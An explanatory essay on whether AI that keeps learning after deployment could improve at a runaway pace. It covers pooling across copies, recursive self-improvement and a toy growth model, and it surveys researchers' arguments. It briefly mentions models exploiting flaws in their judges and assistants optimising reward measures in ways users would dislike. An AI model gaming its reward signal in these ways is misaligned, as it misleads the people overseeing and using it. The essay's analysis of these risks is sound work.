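# Could AI That Keeps Learning from Experience Improve at a Runaway Pace?

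## Continual learning and what "runaway" would mean

In artificial intelligence, continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after a system goes into use, without loss of its earlier abilities. People routinely learn this way. A bookkeeper, for example, is better at the job in the third year than in the first week. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly do not, because they do nearly all their learning before release.

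Many researchers want AI models to keep learning from experience, and some expect dramatic results. If copies of one model do millions of jobs at once, and each copy learns from all the others, the model might improve explosively, with each gain bringing the next one sooner. Sceptics answer that what users do and say provides a weak, slow and noisy signal to learn from. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a surprising amount of it comes from people using the same few words for different processes.

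### How a model is made and released

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to input. They start out random. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict a huge body of human writing piece by piece and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce its errors. Later stages shape the model's behaviour. The most important is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score called the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that these later stages have begun to match and exceed pretraining in the computing power they use.

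After training, the weights stop changing. During deployment, the period in which people use the model, every copy runs on the same weights. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes the standard model as invariant over time and across users, so the same question draws on the same spread of possible answers in March and in June, whoever asks it. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights, as the news site Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*.

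Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, point out that coding assistants keep measuring how often programmers accept their suggestions, and ride-sharing platforms keep counting completed rides, while the policy behind the service typically stays fixed after release. Developers can use these records to train a new version that replaces the old one. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count new versions as continual learning, because the adaptation is neither continuous nor automatic. The distinction depends partly on how often the model is retrained. A company that retrained its model every night on the day's corrections would have something very close to a continual learner, even if an engineer had to approve each new version.

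### Three ways to learn on the job

Suppose a furniture importer sets up an AI assistant to keep its books. On the first day, the assistant records the sea freight on a container of chairs as a shipping expense. The firm's accountant objects that freight on incoming goods belongs in the cost of the stock.

The quickest way for the assistant to absorb the correction is in-context learning. The correction is now in the model's context, so the assistant treats the remaining invoices accordingly, with no change to its weights. The lesson is lost when the session ends. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, describes the same thing happening when he writes essays with a model. The first few paragraphs of suggestions are bad, Patel rewrites them, and the suggestions become good, but by the end of the session the model has lost everything it had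 learned about his style.

External memory gets round this. The assistant writes a note, "inbound freight goes into stock", and reads it at the start of later sessions. Claude's apparent memory of its users works this way, drawing on a separate database. Notes last, and the accountant can read and correct them, but they can leave out important information. Patel found that Claude Code, a programming tool that compresses long sessions into summaries, would often undo a hard-won improvement because the summary omitted the reason for it. Similarly, a freight note that doesn't give its reason is little help in deciding how to record customs duty.

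The remaining way is a weight update, in which the developer or an automatic process trains the model on the month's corrected entries. Afterwards the assistant books freight correctly without a note, and if the training went well, it may also handle customs duty correctly. The danger is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites this as the reason current language models stay largely static.

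Researchers disagree about which of the three count as continual learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat them all as levels of it, while *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* says that it typically requires the weights to change. If the improvement has to last, in-context learning doesn't count, and external memory counts only under certain conditions. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) says that a gain from experience must survive delay and interference, stay open to revision when the world changes, and carry over to cases beyond the remembered ones. The assistant would have to be able to use the importer's freight note in December, among several hundred other notes, drop it if the accounting rules changed, and apply what it learned to customs duty.

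Some evidence suggests that the choice of method matters in practice. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) reports a test of eight methods on one small open model, Qwen3-8B, which had to learn three unrelated tasks in a row. A method that only rewrote the model's instructions gained almost 40% on financial questions, then lost nearly all of that gain once training moved on to biology. Only one method finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. It changed the model's weights while pulling the model towards its own previous version. The test covered only one small model and three tasks, but the result is evidence against the idea that good enough instructions can replace training.

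### One customer or everybody

A lesson also has to be stored somewhere. The developer can confine it to one customer, commonly with a technique called low-rank adaptation, which leaves the main weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, and Google sells it to business customers who want to adapt its Gemini models. Only the importer's assistant then gets freight right. If every customer's copy keeps learning this way, the copies become more and more different from one another.

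The developer can instead add the correction to the one model that all customers share. A garden centre on another continent then has its freight booked correctly from the first day. A law firm gets the same correction but has no use for it, and any error or trade secret in the importer's books can spread to other customers in the same way. Memory can also be either private to each customer or shared among them, so sharing lessons does not strictly require updating the model's weights.

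### Gathering, pooling and recursion

An assistant that improves over a year at one firm is gathering experience. However fast its processor, it sees one year-end close per year.

Pooling means combining what many copies have learned into one shared model. Ten thousand copies, each at a different firm, can handle ten thousand year-ends in a single January. Human bookkeepers also pool their experience, through textbooks and shop talk, but much more slowly. Genewein and colleagues list software's advantages: copies can exchange complete records of what they saw and did, and identical copies can even average the adjustments that training would make to their weights. They also caution that observing another party's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make them.

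Patel predicts that pooling will lead to something like a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", with one AI in effect learning every job in the world. Patel distinguishes this from the better-known scenario in which models write smarter successors, and thinks it could happen without further progress in algorithms.

Recursion is a change in the way the system learns. Suppose the bookkeeping model works out which accountants give reliable corrections and rewrites the procedure that turns corrections into training, so that the next hundred corrections teach it more than the last hundred. It has become better at learning as well as at bookkeeping, and only the improvement in learning is recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It uses "persistent adaptation" for systems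 that carry changes into later sessions, and "recursive development" for systems that modify the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit their future updates. Many current systems show only persistent adaptation. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an older classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and finds that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve.

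Runaway improvement could come from a research operation made up of people, AI agents and automated tests, rather than a lone program editing its own code. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), such an operation would qualify if the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself show that this is happening.

Ordinary usage is much looser. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) applied "recursive self-improvement" to models that learn as they go, which on the strict definition is only gathering. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and its *When AI builds itself* says that "we are not there yet". Toby Ord uses the term more broadly in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, for everything from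 humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, whether or not intelligence explodes. Ord's usage does make clear that a loop can be recursive and still fizzle if each round improves the learning by less than the round before.

A model that has learned the books of five hundred firms may need only a handful of corrections to learn the next firm's, even though nobody has changed its learning procedure. Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, calls this positive transfer and gives the example of a mathematician who learns each new concept faster because of the hundreds already learned. Lampinen also thinks this is where language models are weakest as continual learners. Positive transfer falls between pooling and recursion. If it is strong, pooled experience could speed up its own growth without recursion in the strict sense, but if it is weak, pooling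 produces a model that has learned more and still learns at the old pace.

### A jump, steady growth and a runaway

Suppose someone tracks the assistant's error rate and records how long each halving takes. The figures here are invented to show three patterns.

| Pattern | First halving | Second halving | Third halving | Fourth halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | 1 month | 2 months | never | never |
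| Steady growth | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Runaway improvement | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months | 1 month |

In a one-off jump, the developer gives the model a new source of lessons, and the model's performance rises steeply, then levels off once it has learned most of what that source can teach. The gain may still be large enough to upend an industry.

Growth is steady if its rate stays constant, even if that rate is very high. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, based on trends that have held for a decade. This growth is exponential, so the amount added increases every year, but each tenfold increase takes the same amount of time.

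In runaway improvement, each halving arrives sooner than the one before because the model has already improved. In the table, the runaway case shows the least progress for most of the first year. At eight months it has managed one halving, against two for each of the others. By month fifteen it has overtaken both, and if the pattern could continue, infinitely many halvings would fit in before month sixteen, a point mathematicians call a singularity. Real systems do not get there, because frictions bend the curve into an S-shape well before. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows where those frictions will set in for AI research done by AI. In practice, a runaway would therefore be a period of acceleration of unknown length, and an observer could easily mistake the steep part of a jump for the start of one.

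It is also hard to tell from a chart why errors are falling faster. The developer may have signed up more customers, bought more chips or hired more engineers, in which case the acceleration comes from outside the loop. But if the customers came because the assistant had improved, their corrections are part of the loop. The error rate in bookkeeping alone is a poor measure, because the measured rate cannot fall much below the rate at which accountants disagree with each other. A better measure is the number of corrections the model needs to master payroll after bookkeeping, then stock control after payroll. If that number keeps shrinking while the developer's own inputs stay level, experience is making the model a faster learner.

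### The steps of the loop

For learning after release to run away, a whole sequence has to work, and go on working as it repeats.

1. *Experience.* Copies of the model do work that still contains something for them to learn.
2. *Signal.* Something indicates how well each copy did: an accountant's correction, a rejected invoice, a customer who never comes back.
3. *Update.* A training process, or the model itself, turns that signal into a change in weights or stored notes.
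4. *Retention.* The change lasts, and earlier abilities survive it.
5. *Pooling.* Lessons from many copies combine in one model without cancelling each other out.
6. *The next round.* The improved model goes back to work and gets more out of the new experience than its predecessor got out of the old. Without this, the rest of the loop produces a jump, or at best steady growth.

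## The case that learning from experience leads to rapid gains

The case for rapid gains rests mainly on two arguments. David Silver, known for the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that AI will go far beyond people only when it learns from its own experience, because useful human writing is running out. Patel's argument relies instead on pooling what many copies of an AI learn. Sutton also expects many separate minds, whereas Patel imagined one.

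### Why imitation runs out

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that a model can become competent at many things by imitating human text, but that improving a strong model requires very good text, most of which developers have used up or soon will. They add that progress from imitation alone is "demonstrably slowing", though they give no figures. Human text also lacks knowledge that people have yet to discover, such as new theorems.

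A developer could have a program generate extra training data, but a strong enough model will outgrow any fixed method of generating it. The source of data has to improve along with the model, and experience can do this. For example, a chess program that plays against itself always faces an opponent of its own strength.

Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that in 2024 became the first to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated about 100 million more, a thousand for every human one, by trial and error with software that checks each proof. This is strong evidence that, under the right conditions, experience can supply far more data than humans do. But AlphaProof's conditions were unusually favorable. A proof checker returns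 a result almost at once, costs little to run and is practically never wrong, whereas an accountant's corrections are slower, more expensive and sometimes mistaken.

### What an experiential learner would do differently

Silver and Sutton want AI to have a continuous stream of experience instead of short, separate conversations. A health assistant connected to someone's watch could follow their sleep and exercise for months, and could recommend something unpleasant this week because it would improve their health by summer. In a footnote to their paper, they allow adaptation "by any means", including weight updates and in-context learning.

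The learner would also act on the world directly, by running code, operating a computer or controlling laboratory equipment, and would see the results. It could then find strategies that no human had thought to demonstrate.

Rewards matter most here, because sceptics consider the reward signal the weakest part of the loop. Usually, a person judges a model's answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and think it limits what the model can learn, since a rater who doesn't see the value of an unusual idea will give it a low score. A grounded reward measures the result of acting on the answer, and it can still come from a human. For example, an expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging, while someone who bakes the cake and reports that it tasted good is giving a grounded reward.

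The world offers plenty to measure, from exam results to sales to carbon dioxide levels, but a general assistant cannot pursue the same number for everybody. Silver and Sutton suggest letting the user's goal determine which measurements count. A neural network would take in the assistant's dealings with the user and the environment, and put out a single number as the reward. For someone who wants to get fitter, a much simplified version might be:

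reward = a × hours of sleep + b × steps walked − c × resting heart rate

The assistant learns from this number every day. The user occasionally says how satisfied they are, and that feedback adjusts a, b and c. If the user is walking further but feels exhausted, b goes down and a goes up. The user's satisfaction is the upper-level goal, but the assistant learns mostly from the measured outcomes at the lower level.

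If this worked, it would answer much of the complaint that users are poor teachers. The user would not have to know how to get fit, only whether the results were welcome. Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of autonomous learning, but they only sketch the scheme and report no test of it. It also needs measurements that track what the user wants closely enough that the assistant cannot improve them in ways the user would dislike before the user next gives feedback. Silver and Sutton expect trial and error to correct many bad reward functions, but concede that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

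The remaining change is in planning. A model that reasons by imitating human thought can inherit human mistakes. Silver and Sutton suggest that a model trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. They propose that the learner build a world model, which predicts the consequences of its actions, and correct that model whenever a prediction is wrong. The health assistant could then compare the likely effects of recommending a gym and recommending a podcast before doing either.

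This part is a long way from working in general. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton said that the field had no system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it. He said mathematics and board games are easier because their rules are known in advance. Khurram Javed, his former student, made the narrower claim that no system does this with a model built on abstractions it discovered for itself. Javed's version is safer, since the 2025 paper cites a program that mastered chess, Go and Atari games by planning with a learned model.

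### What Silver and Sutton predict

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that learning from experience will unlock capabilities in many domains "that surpass those possessed by any human". They expect AI that designs and runs its own experiments to develop new materials and drugs at an unprecedented pace. They think today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a good enough foundation for these advances.

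Silver and Sutton predict superhuman ability, and possibly very fast progress, but they don't predict that progress will keep speeding up. They describe a loop in which a stronger learner generates better data, but they use it to explain how the learner avoids running out of material. They never say that each gain will make the next one come sooner. They mention AI self-improvement only to point out something that may slow it down. A new drug needs trials in real patients however quickly an AI designed it, and this wait may be a "natural brake". Their forecast would fit a jump, steady growth or a runaway.

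### Patel's argument from merged copies

Patel's June 2025 essay comes closer to predicting an explosion. Its argument has roughly these steps:

1. People become good at their jobs mainly through experience in them, and current models are much less useful than they could be because they can't learn this way.
2. Developers will eventually build a model that learns on the job as a person does.
3. Copies of this model will work throughout the economy, in many different jobs.
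4. Unlike human workers, the copies can merge what they have learned.

The conclusion is Patel's "broadly deployed intelligence explosion": such an AI "might functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly" with no further progress in algorithms.

The argument needs no better algorithms once a model can learn on the job, but building such a model would itself be a large algorithmic advance. Patel (2025) describes the merging in more detail in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, crediting the idea to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Specialised agents do jobs and send what they learn back to a "hive mind" model, which absorbs it in batches. Each agent would have a common core of reasoning ability plus whatever its job requires.

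If ten thousand copies each work for a year, the merged model gains ten thousand years of experience, as much as 250 people acquire over forty-year careers. Another year of work by the same copies adds only another ten thousand years. Patel argued in 2025 that a model could come to know an enormous amount in a short time this way, but his argument has no step in which knowing more makes the model learn faster. "Explosion" therefore describes the size and suddenness of the change better than its acceleration.

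### Whether models need to learn as people do

Patel supports the first step with an analogy to learning the saxophone. Suppose a student tries to play, makes a mistake and has to leave, and the teacher writes instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument either. Patel thinks no set of instructions, however polished, would get one of these students to play Charlie Parker. He thinks giving a model better notes is much like giving these students better instructions.

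Developers could instead train the model for each task, but Patel doubts that this would be practical. He describes a dinner at which a biologist mentioned having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that training a model to do it would be easy. Patel argues that nobody will build a training pipeline for every such task, because her laboratory prepares slides in its own way and the next small task is different. In his view, human workers are valuable because they can do these tasks without a custom training pipeline.

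Nathan Lambert (2025), a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replies in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that continual learning of this kind "doesn't matter" for the path AI is on. He thinks Patel wants AI to learn the way humans do, while the industry is trying to improve the kind of system it already has. Language models already pick up context very quickly, and Lambert expects larger systems with more context to eventually do something indistinguishable from human learning on the job, without a special breakthrough. The research group Epoch AI offers some support. It reports that the amount of text models can take in at once has grown about thirtyfold a year, and it describes very long inputs as one possible approach to continual learning.

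In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is also unconvinced by Patel's saxophone analogy. He argues that the notes can run to hundreds of thousands of words, the student can write programs and call on other students, and the teacher can start again with the same student as often as necessary. Patel also complains that a model needs several paragraphs of correction before it grasps his style, and Mowshowitz suggests giving it a collection of such corrections at the start.

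That would probably fix the essay-writing problem. It is less convincing for the macrophages, because someone would first have to notice what makes this laboratory's slides different and describe it. Lambert's position also weakens Patel's conclusion less than it might seem to. If larger models with better memory can learn on the job, the ability arrives sooner and more easily, but what they learn still stays with one customer unless the developer finds a way to share it.

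### How large the gap is

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Mowshowitz reprints, agrees with Patel that learning on the job is very useful, but sees no difference in kind between human learning and reinforcement learning. Greenblatt guesses that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and then adjust a great deal. Reinforcement learning could work the same way, but models are less reliable at judging their own work, especially when training rewards them for finding flaws in the judge, and they learn less from each experience (lower sample efficiency).

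If the gap is a matter of degree, it can close gradually, and Greenblatt says it is closing. There was little public evidence for this in 2025. When a reader asked for evidence that reinforcement learning was becoming more sample-efficient, the answer was mostly indirect: companies have strong reasons to work on it, gains in pretraining should partly carry over, and smarter models seem to need fewer examples.

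Greenblatt also gives a reason to doubt that human-level learning would take little computation. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ operations soon, the equivalent of over 3,000 lifetimes. An AI that learned as much from each experience as the best human learners do, using no more computation than the brain, would therefore become vastly superhuman almost immediately. So either AI will keep learning less from each experience, or it will need far more computation than a person to learn each lesson. In the second case, whether gains come "quite rapidly", in Patel's words, depends on how many chips are available. Greenblatt expects AI to fully automate AI research before it matches the best human learners, in which case any explosion might begin in the laboratory.

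Having many copies could make up for poor sample efficiency. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, argued this in a comment on Patel's December essay. Even if a model needs a thousand times as much data as a person to learn a skill, tens of thousands of copies collecting data together can learn it faster. With perfect sharing, 20,000 copies would take a twentieth of the time a person would. Kokotajlo also acknowledged that nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. The method works well for bookkeeping but not for running a central bank through a financial crisis.

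The commentator Vladimir Nesov raised a different doubt around the end of 2025, after Anthropic and Google DeepMind had hinted at continual learning for 2026. Nesov thinks pretraining produces general but shallow intelligence, while reinforcement learning produces deep, creative skill only in the narrow areas for which developers have built training tasks by hand. Early continual learning might adapt a model to its workplace only at the shallow level. Such a model could be worth a lot of money and displace enough workers to alarm the public without being much closer to general intelligence or notably more dangerous.

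Another commentator objected that it would still let models carry out much longer tasks. Nesov then limited the claim to 2026–2028 and excluded systems that set up their own reinforcement learning to acquire whatever skill they lack. This exception matters a great deal for Patel's argument. A million copies that each learn where a firm keeps its files and how its manager likes reports would produce a very well-informed model, but superintelligence would require them to learn deep skills, which would probably take practice as well as observation.

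### A sudden breakthrough or a gradual one

Patel never expected on-the-job learning to arrive all at once. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human, and he expected companies to release broken early versions well before then. In a December essay, he compared the process to in-context learning, which GPT-3 showed to be powerful in 2020 but developers are still improving. He thought companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

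If the ability to learn from experience arrives gradually, it is harder for one company to get far ahead of its rivals. Patel concedes that a single laboratory would win the race if it suddenly had a complete solution. He instead expected one company to make some initial progress, and its rivals to work out how by using the product and soon release slightly better versions. He notes that people had also expected chat users and synthetic data to give the leader a growing advantage, but competition became fiercer. He also expected each additional working copy of the model to teach it less than the one before.

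Others expected faster progress. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thought this limitation might last only until somebody found a trick, as happened when developers applied reinforcement learning to models' written reasoning. According to Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence the problem was easier than it looked, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, was much less hopeful. Liu told Transformer that a model with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was solving, whereas existing methods depend on people supplying neatly packaged data.

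In August 2026, *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Patel, 2026) still described such learning as something to come, but Patel had become more worried about a runaway leader. He predicted that once deployment is part of training, the returns to being ahead "will accelerate", because the best model attracts the most difficult and useful work, learns from it, and becomes better still. The 2025 version of the argument lacked this step.

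Patel doesn't explain how the prediction fits with his earlier view that rivals would catch up. Perhaps rivals can copy a method but not the work that customers have already given to the leader. He expects companies to compete for that work by offering discounts to customers who let the model train on their sessions, or by withholding the best models from those who refuse. Companies would also have reason to release models sooner. He says that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it in June, and that with continual learning the delay would mean four months of lost experience.

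The same essay also gives reasons to be less certain about the merged model. Patel expects AI minds to become more diverse as they learn from different experiences. He also admits that combining many separately updated sets of weights may be harder than updating one customer's set, though he trusts developers to manage it.

### Oak Lab and the case for many minds

Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. They start from what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, if only because it contains so many other minds. A learner's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, and the learner has to keep adjusting it to the part of the world it is in, as a person does after moving to a new city.

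In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Javed said the missing piece is "absolutely an algorithmic gap", not a matter of infrastructure or privacy. Updating a whole model on a single new example leads to catastrophic forgetting. To prevent this, Oak Lab wants the system to learn a separate learning speed for each weight, so that most weights barely change in response to a new example. Javed doubts that developers could add this to an existing model. They would have to train a new one from scratch, and it would learn how to learn while acquiring knowledge.

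They aim to build a mind with a trillion weights that keeps its knowledge consistent as it learns and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed said this is impossible with current technology but could be feasible in five to ten years. Sutton reasoned that computing efficiency improves about a hundredfold in a decade, so to reach 20 watts in ten years, the design would have to run on 2,000 watts today. Javed thinks the right algorithm could already use less power than that, but they presented no working system to show it.

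Oak Lab's founders agree with Patel that learning must continue after release, and Sutton expects people to copy a trained agent rather than train each one from scratch. But they disagree with him about what happens next. When asked whether success would mean a single mind that could do everything, Sutton said there would be a single design and many minds. Javed added that one system cannot learn infinitely many things. He also thinks it is inefficient to update one shared model on everyone's data, because a user with something specific to teach it has to compete with 100,000 others.

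The hypothesis allows for a merged model that is better than any person at every ordinary job, since the number of jobs is finite. But it suggests that this model would always have less information about a particular firm than a copy that had stayed there, and that some of what the copy learned would be useless elsewhere.

### What the explosive version assumes

For pooled experience to produce a large and sudden gain, several things have to be true of the world:

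- Most valuable work, and not just mathematics and coding, produces outcomes that a system can measure often and accurately enough to learn from.
- A deployed model can turn those outcomes into deep and lasting skill, from about as little experience as a person needs or from an amount that its many copies can realistically collect.
- One model can hold what the copies learn in different jobs, and a good part of it is useful outside the job where a copy learned it.
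- Customers allow the developer to train on their work.

These would be enough for a model that knows almost every job. For its improvement to run away, more has to hold:

- A model that has learned more also learns faster, or attracts enough new and instructive work to have the same effect.
- This effect outweighs the shrinking value of each additional copy's experience.
- The time it takes for real events to play out, such as a drug trial or a financial year, does not set the pace.

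## When experience speeds up its own growth

As an AI model improves, it may attract more work and learn more from each hour of it, but the returns from additional experience also tend to diminish. A simple mathematical model shows when the gains outweigh the diminishing returns. It uses made-up numbers for illustration and is not a forecast for any real system.

### The growth equation

Let D be the useful experience that the bookkeeping assistant has accumulated, and C its capability. Suppose that capability grows as a power of experience:

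C = D^a

Returns diminish faster when a is smaller. To double its capability, the assistant needs four times as much experience if a is 0.5, and 1,024 times as much if a is 0.1.

Experience in turn arrives at a rate that depends on capability:

rate of new experience = k × C^(b + g)

Here k sets the initial pace. The exponent b describes how usage grows with capability, so when b is 1, an assistant that becomes twice as capable gets twice as much work. The exponent g describes how the amount learned from each unit of use grows with capability. When g is 0, the assistant always learns the same amount from an accountant's correction, but when g is 1, doubling its capability doubles that amount.

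Replacing C with D^a leaves an equation in experience alone:

dD/dt = k × D^p, where p = a × (b + g)

The left-hand side is the rate at which experience grows. Dividing both sides by D gives the percentage growth rate, k × D^(p − 1). If p is below 1, this rate falls as experience accumulates, so the assistant keeps improving but more and more slowly. If p is exactly 1, the rate stays at k and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the rate rises with experience until something limits it. Without a limit, D in the equation becomes infinite at a finite date.

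*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a general version of this rule. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the strengths of its links, and acceleration sustains itself when the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1. The assistant has one loop through usage, with strength a × b, and another through better learning, with strength a × g. Both contain a, so if experience is worth little, the usage loop can make up for it only if b is very large.

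### Working the numbers

When a = 0.1, b = 1 and g = 0, p is 0.1. The assistant then needs 1,024 times as much experience to double its capability, and after it doubles, experience arrives twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 512 times as long as the one before, and in the long run the total elapsed time also grows about 512-fold with each doubling.

Suppose that, at its starting pace, the assistant would need a year to gather as much experience as it began with. The first 10% improvement would then take about eighteen months. The first doubling would take 568 years, and the second would take about 290,000 more.

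The picture changes completely at a = 0.5. With the same starting pace, the successive doublings of capability take:

| b + g | p | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | 192 months |
| 2 | 1 | 17 months | 17 months | 17 months | 17 months |
| 3 | 1.5 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |

In the bottom row, the equation reaches infinity at month 24, when the assistant in the top row has just doubled for the first time. Yet the first doublings are not very different, and a developer who saw only one could attribute it to a good year. A developer can learn little about p from the gain in a single round of retraining on user data. To see whether the pace is rising, the developer needs at least two rounds, with other inputs held constant.

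The equation also assumes that the assistant benefits from each lesson immediately, but developers update models in rounds. If the developer in the bottom row retrained only every three months, capability at month 24 would be about 4.2 times its starting level instead of infinite. Growth would still be a runaway in the ordinary sense, with capability reaching about 41 times its starting level a year later.

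Toby Ord proves that if each trip around the loop takes some minimum time, growth can be faster than exponential but cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large the gain per trip. Reaching infinity would require the trips to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. Ord thinks it is much more likely that trips have a minimum length. In that case, if each trip improves the system by a constant proportion, growth settles into a fast exponential and later levels off as the system approaches a ceiling.

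### Changing the scale

Capability has no natural unit, but p is the same whichever power of C we use to measure it. Suppose another firm scores the same assistant by C² instead of C. Its value of a is twice as large, because C² = D^(2a). Its value of b + g is half as large, because a given rise in usage now goes with a bigger rise in the score. The two changes cancel, so p stays the same.

On the rival's scale, each doubling takes only about 23 times as long as the one before, rather than 512 times, even though the assistant's improvement hasn't changed. A claim about how long a doubling takes therefore means little without the scale.

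Some changes of scale use a logarithm rather than a power. Ord's example is chess, where Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength, so programs that improve roughly linearly in Elo improve exponentially on the basic measure. A logarithm can make faster-than-exponential growth look much slower, but it can't remove a singularity, because if a quantity grows without bound in finite time, so does its logarithm.

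A score can also go to infinity without anything strange happening. If an AI bookkeeper's score is its average time between mistakes, an infinite score just means that it has stopped making them. It would be an excellent bookkeeper, but not necessarily good at anything else.

### What limits usage, and why g is different

Usage can grow very fast for a while. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in one quarter. Revenue is only a rough proxy for usage. These figures also show growth over time, whereas b is growth in response to capability. Lower prices, new sales staff and new products bring in customers too.

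However large b is at first, it has to fall, because there are only so many firms and each has only one set of books. A market leader can keep growing by taking customers from its rivals, which is one way to read Patel's later prediction of accelerating returns for the best model. That growth ends when the rivals have no customers left.

Extra copies also need chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing fourfold a year in November 2026 and OpenAI's threefold, while demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. If the supply of computing power alone determined usage, and usage grew fourfold a year, capability would double every year with a = 0.5 and grow by about 15% a year with a = 0.1. In both cases, growth would be steady and driven from outside the loop.

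Once usage stops rising with capability, b is zero and p equals a × g. If a = 0.5, a runaway requires g above 2, which means each doubling of capability must more than quadruple what the assistant learns from a correction. If a = 0.1, it requires g above 10, and each doubling must multiply that amount by more than a thousand.

This is why g is the recursive term. It is positive only if the learner itself is improving, through a better training procedure or through positive transfer from what it already knows. But g is also limited, because a correction contains only so much information, and an assistant that already extracts nearly all of it has little left to gain. Researchers also dispute whether AI laboratories can raise sample efficiency enough to matter.

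### Patel's power law and the long tail

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel guessed that deploying more copies of a model would bring diminishing returns, with capability perhaps following a power law in the number of copies. In his example of a model doing consulting work, the first thousand copies each learn a great deal and the next thousand learn less. He doubted that the millionth would see something very important that the other 999,999 had missed.

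If it does, the size of the exponent matters a lot. Going from a thousand copies to a million would multiply capability by about 32 if the exponent were 0.5, but would only double it if the exponent were 0.1. Patel gave no figure for the exponent. A power law alone doesn't rule out a runaway, because a large enough b + g makes up for a small a.

One objection is that many jobs have a long tail of rare cases. In AI research or physical work, even the billionth copy might meet something important that no other copy had seen. This is plausible, and it would mean that AI could keep learning from deployment, though not necessarily quickly.

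To see why, suppose the assistant makes mistakes only on kinds of transaction it has never seen. Suppose also that the second most common kind turns up a quarter as often as the most common, the third a ninth as often, and so on. Its error rate then roughly halves each time its experience quadruples. If capability is one divided by the error rate, a is 0.5.

If the job has a longer tail, with the second kind of transaction turning up 46% as often as the first and the third 30% as often, the assistant can always find something new, but each new kind is so rare that a falls to about 0.1. In a job with only a few hundred kinds of transaction, the assistant would soon have nothing left to learn. So a long tail keeps the millionth copy valuable but also makes the loop less likely to run away.

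### A large jump without a runaway

Pooling can produce large gains even when p is zero. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a scenario in which 1,000 people in each job wear cameras and record their screens. Within four months, an AI would have about 300 years of experience in every job. If it began with the equivalent of three years' experience and a is 0.5, it would become about ten times as capable. Another tenfold gain would take about 30,000 years of experience, which the same people would take about 30 years to record. The AI's improvement would not speed up the supply of experience, because these people would produce the same recordings however good it became.

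Copies that learn from their own work do have feedback, but pooling their lessons does not by itself strengthen that feedback. Combining the lessons of ten thousand copies multiplies k by up to ten thousand, or by less if the lessons overlap. But k does not appear in p, so the assistant moves along the same curve, much faster. This would eventually put it about thirteen doublings ahead of a copy learning alone in the top row of the table, and about one and a half doublings ahead with a = 0.1 and b + g = 1.

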